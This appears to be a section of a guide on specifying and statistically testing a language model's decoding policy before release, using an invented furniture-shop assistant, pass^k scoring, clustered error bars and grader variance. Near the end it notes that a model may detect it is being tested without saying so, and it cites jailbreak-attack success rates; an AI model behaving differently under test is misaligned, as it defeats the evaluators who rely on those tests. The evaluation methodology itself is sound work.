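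### Setting limits on failures

"The assistant must not loop" is too vague to test because it doesn't define a loop or set an acceptable rate. A testable requirement needs a precise event, a named set of prompts, a maximum rate and a confidence level. For example, an operator could require that, with 95% confidence, fewer than 0.5% of answers to the 2,000 questions in set A reach the length limit.

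The limit should apply to the upper confidence bound, because the observed rate may be low by luck. If 2 of 1,000 answers fail, the observed rate is 0.2%, but the 95% upper bound is about 0.63%. This test wouldn't show that the true rate is below 0.5%, so the operator would need more draws.

The operator can set a limit on the rate of serious failures by dividing the number tolerable in a month by the number of answers the model gives in that month. Different kinds of failure need separate limits, because otherwise a drop in harmless formatting errors could hide a rise in dangerous advice. A specification also needs a minimum for usefulness, because a model that refused every request could meet every limit on harmful or incorrect answers.

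### An illustration: a customer-service assistant

An online furniture shop runs an open-weight reasoning model that answers questions about orders and can approve small refunds. The model produces 200,000 answers a month. The shop and all the numbers in this example are invented. The first half of the decoding specification describes the policy.

| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Model version | A 32-billion-parameter model, with checksums for the weights and the prompt template |
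| Sampler | Temperature 0.6, then top-p 0.95, with no other truncation |
| Source of randomness | A new seed for each request, stored with the answer; no watermark |
| Penalties | None, because answers have to repeat order numbers and product names |
| Length limit | 4,000 tokens, including reasoning; customers never see an unfinished answer |
| Reasoning effort | Low for every request |
| Serving | One fixed version of vLLM, BF16, one type of GPU, batch-invariant kernels off |
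| User changes | None |
| Retries | One, with a new seed, after an unfinished answer or an unreadable command; none after a refusal; staff take over after a second failure |

The second half sets the limits. Each applies to the complete system, including retries, with 95% confidence. The confidence bound for the last row is a lower bound.

| Failure or requirement | What the shop measures | Prompts | Limit |
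|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense | Answers with stray characters or an unreadable command | 10,000 random customer messages | Below 0.1% |
| Loops | Messages that still have no finished answer after the retry | The same 10,000 messages | Below 0.5% |
| Server load | Difference in refund approvals between a quiet and a busy server | 2,000 refund requests, 5 draws each | Below 2 points |
| Priming | Change in refund approvals when the message includes an irrelevant sentence | The same 2,000 requests, with 20 different sentences | Below 2 points |
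| Confident repetition | Questions on which at least 9 of 10 draws give the same wrong answer | 1,000 questions with checked answers | Below 2% |
| Harmful promises | Answers that promise a refund the shop's rules forbid | 30,000 random customer messages, one draw each | Below 0.01% |
| Persistent customers | Draws that promise a forbidden refund, measured separately for each wording | 20 forbidden requests in 10 wordings each, 300 draws per wording | Below 1% for every wording |
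| Usefulness | Messages that the assistant resolves correctly | 1,000 messages, graded by staff | Above 85% |

The shop decided it could tolerate 20 harmful promises a month, so it set the limit at 0.01% of its 200,000 monthly answers. A test of 30,000 messages can show that the assistant meets this limit only if it finds no failures. Staff check every answer that the automatic grader flags, since one false alarm would fail the test. They also check a sample of unflagged answers to see what the grader misses. If the assistant also stated how confident it was, the shop would need a limit on its calibration error.

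The shop measures loops after the retry because it can't reliably calculate the final rate from the first attempt. Suppose 3% of first attempts end without an answer. If failures were independent, only 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.09% of messages would fail twice, well within the limit. But loops tend to occur on hard messages. If 5% of messages cause a loop 60% of the time and the rest never do, the first attempt still fails 3% of the time, but 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 1.8% of messages fail twice, far above the limit.

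The shop doesn't retry after refusals, because each extra attempt would be another chance to produce a forbidden promise.

The assistant has to meet all eight limits before release. If its true rate breaches any one of them, it has at most about a 5% chance of passing that test, and therefore at most that chance of passing all eight. But a good assistant may also fail by chance. With an independent 90% chance of passing each test, it would pass all eight only 43% of the time. The shop can improve those odds with larger samples, but shouldn't rerun a failed test until it passes.

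If the shop used Claude Fable 5.2 instead, the limits could stay the same, but the policy table would change. In the sampler row, the shop would record that Anthropic sets the policy and that AWS lists temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.99 for the previous version. It would enter "unknown" for the seed, number format and hardware, and would have to name any fallback model. Since any of the unknown items could change without notice, the shop would also need to repeat some of the tests regularly after release.

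## How to test a decoding policy before release

To test a decoding policy, an operator samples many outputs under it, grades them, and compares the failure rates with the limits in the specification. The same outputs can give very different scores, depending on how the operator combines the grades for several outputs from one prompt.

### Mean success, pass@k and pass^k

Suppose each draw for a prompt succeeds with probability s, independently of the others. Testers use three scores:

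- Mean success is s, the share of draws that succeed.
- pass@k is the chance that at least one of k draws succeeds, 1 − (1 − s)^k.
- pass^k is the chance that all k draws succeed, s^k.

With s = 0.9 and k = 8, mean success is 90%, pass@8 is almost exactly 100% and pass^8 is 43%. For a whole test, the tester calculates each score for every prompt and then averages over prompts. Two models with the same mean success can therefore have quite different pass@8 and pass^8 scores.

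| Score | 90% success on every prompt | Always right on 90% of prompts, always wrong on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Mean success | 90% | 90% |
| pass@8 | almost 100% | 90% |
| pass^8 | 43% | 90% |

An operator can do more about the second model's failures, for instance by sending the difficult kinds of request to staff. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) similarly says that targeted fixes are possible when an agent fails on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks, but not when its failures change from run to run.

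pass@k suits questions about capability, especially if something can pick out the successful draw, as a program's own tests can. pass^k suits reliability, for example in a process that runs unattended every night. For harm, the relevant number is the chance of at least one harmful draw. If "success" means a harmless answer, this is 1 − pass^k. Scoring harmlessness with pass@k would be a serious mistake, because a model that complied with a dangerous request half the time would get 99.6% at k = 8.

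Estimating pass^k takes some care. If c of n draws for a prompt succeed, raising c/n to the power k gives too high a score on average. With a true success rate of 90% and ten draws per prompt, that method gives about 55% for pass^8 instead of 43%, mainly because every prompt that happens to get ten successes counts as perfect. The unbiased estimate is the share of all possible groups of k draws that contain only successes:

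C(c, k) / C(n, k)

The estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

### Easy tasks, repeated

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured how far these scores diverge on tasks that most people find easy. Its 544 prompts form 136 families of four related variants. In one prompt, the model must look at a picture of coffee mugs and count the ones in front that have no steam rising from them.

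The five best of 18 models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. Their average fell to 86% when a family of variants counted only if the model succeeded consistently, across repeated draws and across the variants. Among 12 models that the researchers compared in detail, scores for consistent success ranged from 19% to 92%. A leaderboard based on pass@k, which counts succeeding at least once, would have shown almost no difference between these 12 models, because they all scored between 98.5% and 100%.

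The drop to 86% reflects both randomness between draws and sensitivity to small changes in the prompt. It is also weak evidence about ordinary traffic, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four draws. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so a text-only assistant might do better.

*SCORE* (Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina, 2025) isolates the effect of the seed by running nine open models from 2024 with five seeds at temperature 0.7. On a multiple-choice test, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy varied by only 2.3 points between seeds, but the model gave the same answer under all five seeds to just 38% of the questions. On competition math, 85% of answers to the easiest problems were the same under different seeds, compared with 30% for the hardest. The smallest model, Qwen2-7B, was the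 most consistent on the multiple-choice test despite its low accuracy, so a test should report accuracy alongside consistency.

### More prompts or more draws?

An average score is uncertain because the tester happened to choose certain prompts and because the model happened to draw certain outputs. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two in one formula. With n prompts and K draws for each, the variance of the average score is

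(V + W/K) / n

V is the variance in success probability across prompts, so it is large when some prompts are easy and others are hard. W is the variance of a single draw around its prompt's success probability, averaged over prompts. More draws per prompt reduce only the second term, while more prompts reduce both.

In Miller's example, success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which gives V = 1/12 and W = 1/6. The table applies these values to a budget of 4,000 draws.

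| Prompts | Draws per prompt | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 1 | 0.8 points |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1.1 points |
| 400 | 10 | 1.6 points |
| 100 | 40 | 3.0 points |

If prompts are free, one draw on each of many prompts gives the most precise average. But good prompts often cost more than draws, because somebody has to write them and check the right answers. If a new prompt costs r times as much as a draw, the best number of draws per prompt is

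K = √(r × W/V)

With the same V and W and a prompt that costs as much as 50 draws, K is 10. If the number of prompts is fixed, taking two draws per prompt instead of one reduces the variance by a third, and taking four halves it, but no number of draws can reduce it by more than two thirds.

These rules apply only to averages. A test of pass^k needs at least k draws per prompt, and a test of what happens when someone keeps resending the same request may need hundreds.

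Testers sometimes lower the temperature to get steadier scores. Miller advises against this unless the lower temperature is the one under study. In the example, greedy decoding turns every success probability above one half into 1 and every one below it into 0. W falls to zero, but V rises from 1/12 to 1/4, which equals the total variance of a single draw at T = 1. The tester therefore gains no precision, and more draws no longer reduce the variance. The average score can also change. If success probabilities are spread evenly from one third to 1, it rises from 67% to 75%.

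### Error bars when draws share a prompt

A common mistake is to treat all the draws as independent. Suppose a tester takes ten draws on each of ten prompts, and the model fails every time on one prompt and never on the others. The failure rate is 10%. The usual formula for 100 independent draws gives a standard error of 3 points, but the test really contains only ten observations. The clustered standard error accounts for this:

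SE = (1/N) × √(Σ_c D_c²)

N is the total number of draws. For each prompt c, D_c is the sum of the differences between its draws' scores and the overall average. The nine good prompts each have a D_c of −1 and the bad one has 9, so the standard error is √90/100, or 9.5 points. When every prompt has the same number of draws, the tester can get nearly the same standard error from the prompts' averages alone.

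Each cluster should contain all the items whose results depend on one another. Ten paraphrases of one request belong together, as do questions about the same passage. Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one on a reading test with many questions per passage, and 1.9 times on a math test with each question in several languages. *evalci* (2026) describes free software that applies these methods to tables of evaluation results. The paper attributes the threefold gap to repeated sampling of the same item. Miller measured it on questions that shared a passage, though the formula is the same in both cases.

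Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) fit a statistical model that estimates both the difficulty of each question and the ability of each language model. NIST, the US standards institute, reports that in many cases this measures the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques, based on results from 22 models on three benchmarks. The approach requires more assumptions than a clustered error, so a tester with one model and one policy gains less from it.

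The best way to compare two policies is to run both on the same prompts and analyze the difference on each prompt. Prompts that are hard under one policy are usually hard under the other, and this shared difficulty cancels out. By Miller's formula, with a correlation of 0.5, an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference requires about 3,900 prompts with one draw per policy, or 1,260 with ten. A test with 198 questions, the size of a popular set of graduate science questions, can reliably detect a difference of 13 points with one draw per policy, or 7.5 points with ten. Many claims that one sampler beats another by two or three points come from tests too small to detect a difference of that size.

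These standard errors don't work for very rare failures. If a test finds no failures, the estimated standard error is zero, which would suggest certainty, so testers should use an exact upper bound or the rule of three, which approximates it.

### When the grader changes its mind

A language model used as a grader adds its own randomness. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, examined *aisev*, an open-source safety-testing tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The tool called its grader without setting a temperature or a seed, so the provider silently applied its default temperature of 1.0. Across 20 identical runs, verdicts on borderline items disagreed up to about 50% of the time.

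Setting the grader's temperature to 0 reduced changes in its verdicts but did not eliminate them. In 690 calls across two providers, one or two of seven borderline items still changed between pass and fail, even when top-k was 1. Tamba notes that testers can't set the temperature to 0 if the grader model's temperature is fixed.

Seven borderline items can't show how much an overall score would change, and the effect on an average may be small. If a grader is about equally likely to pass or fail each of 50 outputs in a set of 1,000, the failure rate typically moves by about 0.35 percentage points between runs. But if a release requires zero failures, one such output can decide whether it goes ahead.

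Grading each output several times helps with some of these cases. If the grader gives the right verdict 80% of the time, a majority of five gradings is right 94% of the time. If the grader is right 50% of the time, the majority is also right only 50% of the time, and a person has to decide or clarify the criteria. Repeated grading also doesn't correct a mistake that the grader makes every time, which only a comparison with human labels can uncover.

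A tester can measure grader randomness separately by storing the outputs and grading them again. Tamba recommends reporting grader disagreement alongside the scores.

### The order of the tests

The prompts used to choose a policy shouldn't be reused to measure its final result. If 20 temperature settings are equally good and each score has a standard error of 1 point, the highest score will be about 1.9 points above average by luck alone. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests keeping two to five items for first experiments, 70% to 80% for tuning, and 20% to 30% for the final result. For rare failures, the final set will usually need a much larger share.

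A sensible sequence then starts with what most users will get and moves on to less common conditions.

1. Test the deployed policy, with the real prompt template, length limit, filters and retries, on a sample that resembles expected traffic. A failure here stops the release, so the operator saves the cost of the later steps.
2. Test the extremes that users can select. The lowest temperature tests for loops, and the highest with the loosest truncation tests for nonsense. Harmful answers may peak somewhere between, so the test should include a middle setting. If the provider fixes the sampler, the extremes may be the lowest and highest reasoning effort.
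3. Test long outputs, using tasks that need most of the length limit, and record loops separately from other outputs that reach it.
4. Run pairs of primed and neutral prompts under the deployed policy.
5. Repeat part of the test under production load, on the servers that will handle real requests. The batches should be as large and as mixed as on a busy day.
6. Rerun a smaller set after any change in serving, including new software, hardware, number formats, default settings or intermediaries.

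The last step requires stored results from the original test. On a batch-invariant server with recorded seeds, an unchanged set-up should reproduce every text exactly, so any difference indicates that the set-up has changed. On an ordinary server, the operator has to compare failure rates instead. If a new fault affects 1% of requests and the checks recognize it, a test of 300 prompts has a 95% chance of detecting it at least once.

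Small differences in set-up can change test results more than a tester expects. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, ran one attack on Llama-3.1-8B with several reasonable versions of the prompt template, number format and token filter. The attack's success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and it fell to 47% without a system prompt.

### Sample sizes for the furniture shop

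The furniture shop's specification set a limit on the rate of each type of failure, to be shown with 95% confidence. The shop can use the limit and the number of draws to work out in advance how many failures it can accept. It should also check how likely a good assistant is to pass. The last column below shows this probability for an assistant whose true failure rate is half the limit.

| Limit | Sample | Failures allowed | Chance of passing |
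|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense below 0.1% | 10,000 messages | 4 | 44% |
| No finished answer below 0.5% | 10,000 messages | 38 | 99% |
| Repeated wrong answer below 2% | 1,000 questions | 12 | 79% |
| Forbidden promise below 0.01% | 30,000 messages | 0 | 22% |

The shop needs 30,000 messages for the last row anyway. If it also checks all of them for nonsense, it can allow 20 failures in the first row's test, and the chance of passing that test rises to 92%. Raising the chance of passing to 80% in the last row would take about 195,000 messages, nearly a month's traffic, with up to 12 failures allowed. The shop might instead keep to 30,000 messages and accept that an assistant needs a true failure rate of about 1 in 285,000, well below the limit, to have a 90% chance of passing.

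The test of the limit for persistent customers is badly designed. With 300 draws per wording, a wording meets the 1% limit only if no draw fails, so the full test of 200 wordings allows no failures in 60,000 draws. An assistant with a failure risk of 1 in 10,000 on every wording, a hundredth of the limit, would pass only 0.25% of the time. If the shop used 630 draws per wording, or 126,000 in total, it could allow two failures on each and still have 95% confidence for any one wording. The same assistant would then pass 99% of the time.

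For server load, the limit is a difference of 2 points in refund approvals, measured on 2,000 requests. If approval probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, one draw per request on each server gives a standard error of 1.3 points. The 95% bound is 1.645 standard errors, or 2.1 points, above the measured difference, so the assistant would fail even if the measured difference were zero. Five draws per request on each server reduce the standard error to 0.58 points, and the assistant then passes if the measured difference is no more than about 1 point. The priming test needs at least as many draws, because the effect may also vary between the 20 irrelevant sentences.

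To show that the assistant answers more than 85% of messages correctly, staff would have to judge about 870 of 1,000 answers correct. An assistant that answers 88% correctly would pass this usefulness test about 85% of the time.

The shop has to set all these numbers before it sees any results. If it doubled the sample only after a failed test, the 95% confidence would no longer hold.

### What official guidance covers

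In January 2026, NIST published a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (AI 800-2) for organizations that run automated benchmark tests of language models. The draft describes its practices as voluntary and preliminary, and NIST invited comments until the end of March. According to Princeton University's comment, the draft names both sources of variation in an average score and lists the number of trials per item as a setting, but presents the choice of that number mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

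The Princeton researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement and use five per task. They tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and found that reliability had improved only slightly between early 2024 and late 2025, while accuracy had risen steadily. Five runs are a reasonable minimum for this purpose, but a failure that occurs in 10% of runs has only a 41% chance of appearing at least once in five.

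The International Network, formerly the network of AI safety institutes, has ten members, including the US, the UK, the EU and Japan. Its guidance builds on NIST's draft and gives more detail about what to record:

- the temperature, top-p and top-k, with reasons for choosing them
- the reasoning effort, the provider and any known details of how it serves the model
- whether safeguards were on
- the number of trials and the method of combining them
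- full logs of the model's outputs and the grader's verdicts, with the versions of the model and the test code

The guidance also warns that outputs vary even at temperature 0. It recommends checking graders against human judgements on a representative sample. To detect faults in how the model is served, it suggests comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating large gaps.

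An evaluator could follow all of this and still leave out part of the decoding policy. The list of sampling settings doesn't mention min-p, penalties or the order of the steps, any of which can change an open model's output. More importantly, the guidance mostly covers tests of what a model can do. It excludes refusal tests, most problems specific to agents, and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Loops, priming and rare harmful answers are largely matters of likelihood, so operators have to extend the guidance to cover them.

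The same details belong in a system card, the report a developer publishes with a new model. A score of 90% could come from one try per question, the best of several tries or a majority vote. Without the settings, the number of attempts and the method of combining them, a reader can't tell whether two developers measured the same thing.

Evaluation reports also often omit error bars. In 2024, Miller called Meta's report on its Llama 3 models a notable exception because it gave confidence intervals for many tests. The intervals for reading tests were probably still too narrow, because Meta had treated questions about the same passage as independent. Beyer and colleagues found that safety researchers rarely reported uncertainty either, and often mixed up single-attempt and multiple-attempt attacks.

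### The cost of testing

A small operator may be able to afford testing on this scale. With the corrected design, the furniture shop needs about 206,000 answers, roughly as many as it gives in a month: 30,000 for random messages, 10,000 for repeated wrong answers, 20,000 each for server load and priming, and 126,000 for persistent customers. At 1,000 tokens each and $10 per million tokens, these would cost about $2,000. Staff time for writing prompts, checking answers and reading flagged outputs would probably cost more.

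The objection is stronger for agents and long reasoning, where one draw may take hours. An operator who can't run every test should start with the failures that could do the most damage and the policy that most users get. The same outputs can also serve several tests, as they do for nonsense and forbidden promises. Operators with access to the weights can use importance sampling to measure rare harms with fewer draws. The International Network leaves open which steps evaluators with few resources should prioritize.

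Small tests give imprecise results. According to Beyer and colleagues, common sets of harmful prompts contain only 100 to 500 items, and researchers often use subsets of as few as 40. If 75 of 150 attacks succeed, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from 42% to 58%. Results from different subsets are also hard to compare, so other researchers have to repeat the experiments.

### When users differ from test prompts

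A precise test result may not hold for real users, because the error bar only describes uncertainty about prompts like those in the test. Customers may write longer messages, use other languages or ask about things nobody expected. Beyer and colleagues point out that common safety prompts are mostly short, repetitive requests in English. A model may also behave differently if something in the prompt suggests a test. The International Network advises evaluators to report any signs of this, and warns that a model may detect a test without mentioning it in its output.

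More draws don't solve either problem. Using real messages with private details removed helps with both, but a new product has none. The operator can instead release the assistant to a small share of customers first. If the shop gave it 1% of its traffic, it would collect 2,000 real messages in a month. If none of them produced a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.15%, which is low enough to rule out frequent nonsense but 15 times the limit on forbidden promises.

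### Monitoring after release

After release, programs can check every answer for stray characters, unreadable commands and outputs that reach the length limit. The shop gives about 6,700 answers a day. If 0.02% of them normally contain nonsense, it should see one or two such answers a day. An alarm set at six a day would go off by chance about once a year. If a serving fault made nonsense ten times as common, the alarm would have a 99% chance of going off on the first full day. That is faster than relying on complaints, which is partly how Anthropic found its token-selection faults in 2025.

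Confident wrong answers are harder to monitor, because they look like right ones. Staff have to read a random sample, and finding no serious errors in 1,000 answers a month would show only that the rate is below about 0.3%. Complaints won't reliably reveal the errors staff miss, because a customer who believes a wrong answer has no reason to report it. Forbidden refunds are easier to stop, because a program can check each refund the assistant approves against the shop's rules and block any that break them before money moves, although the customer may already have read the assistant's promise.
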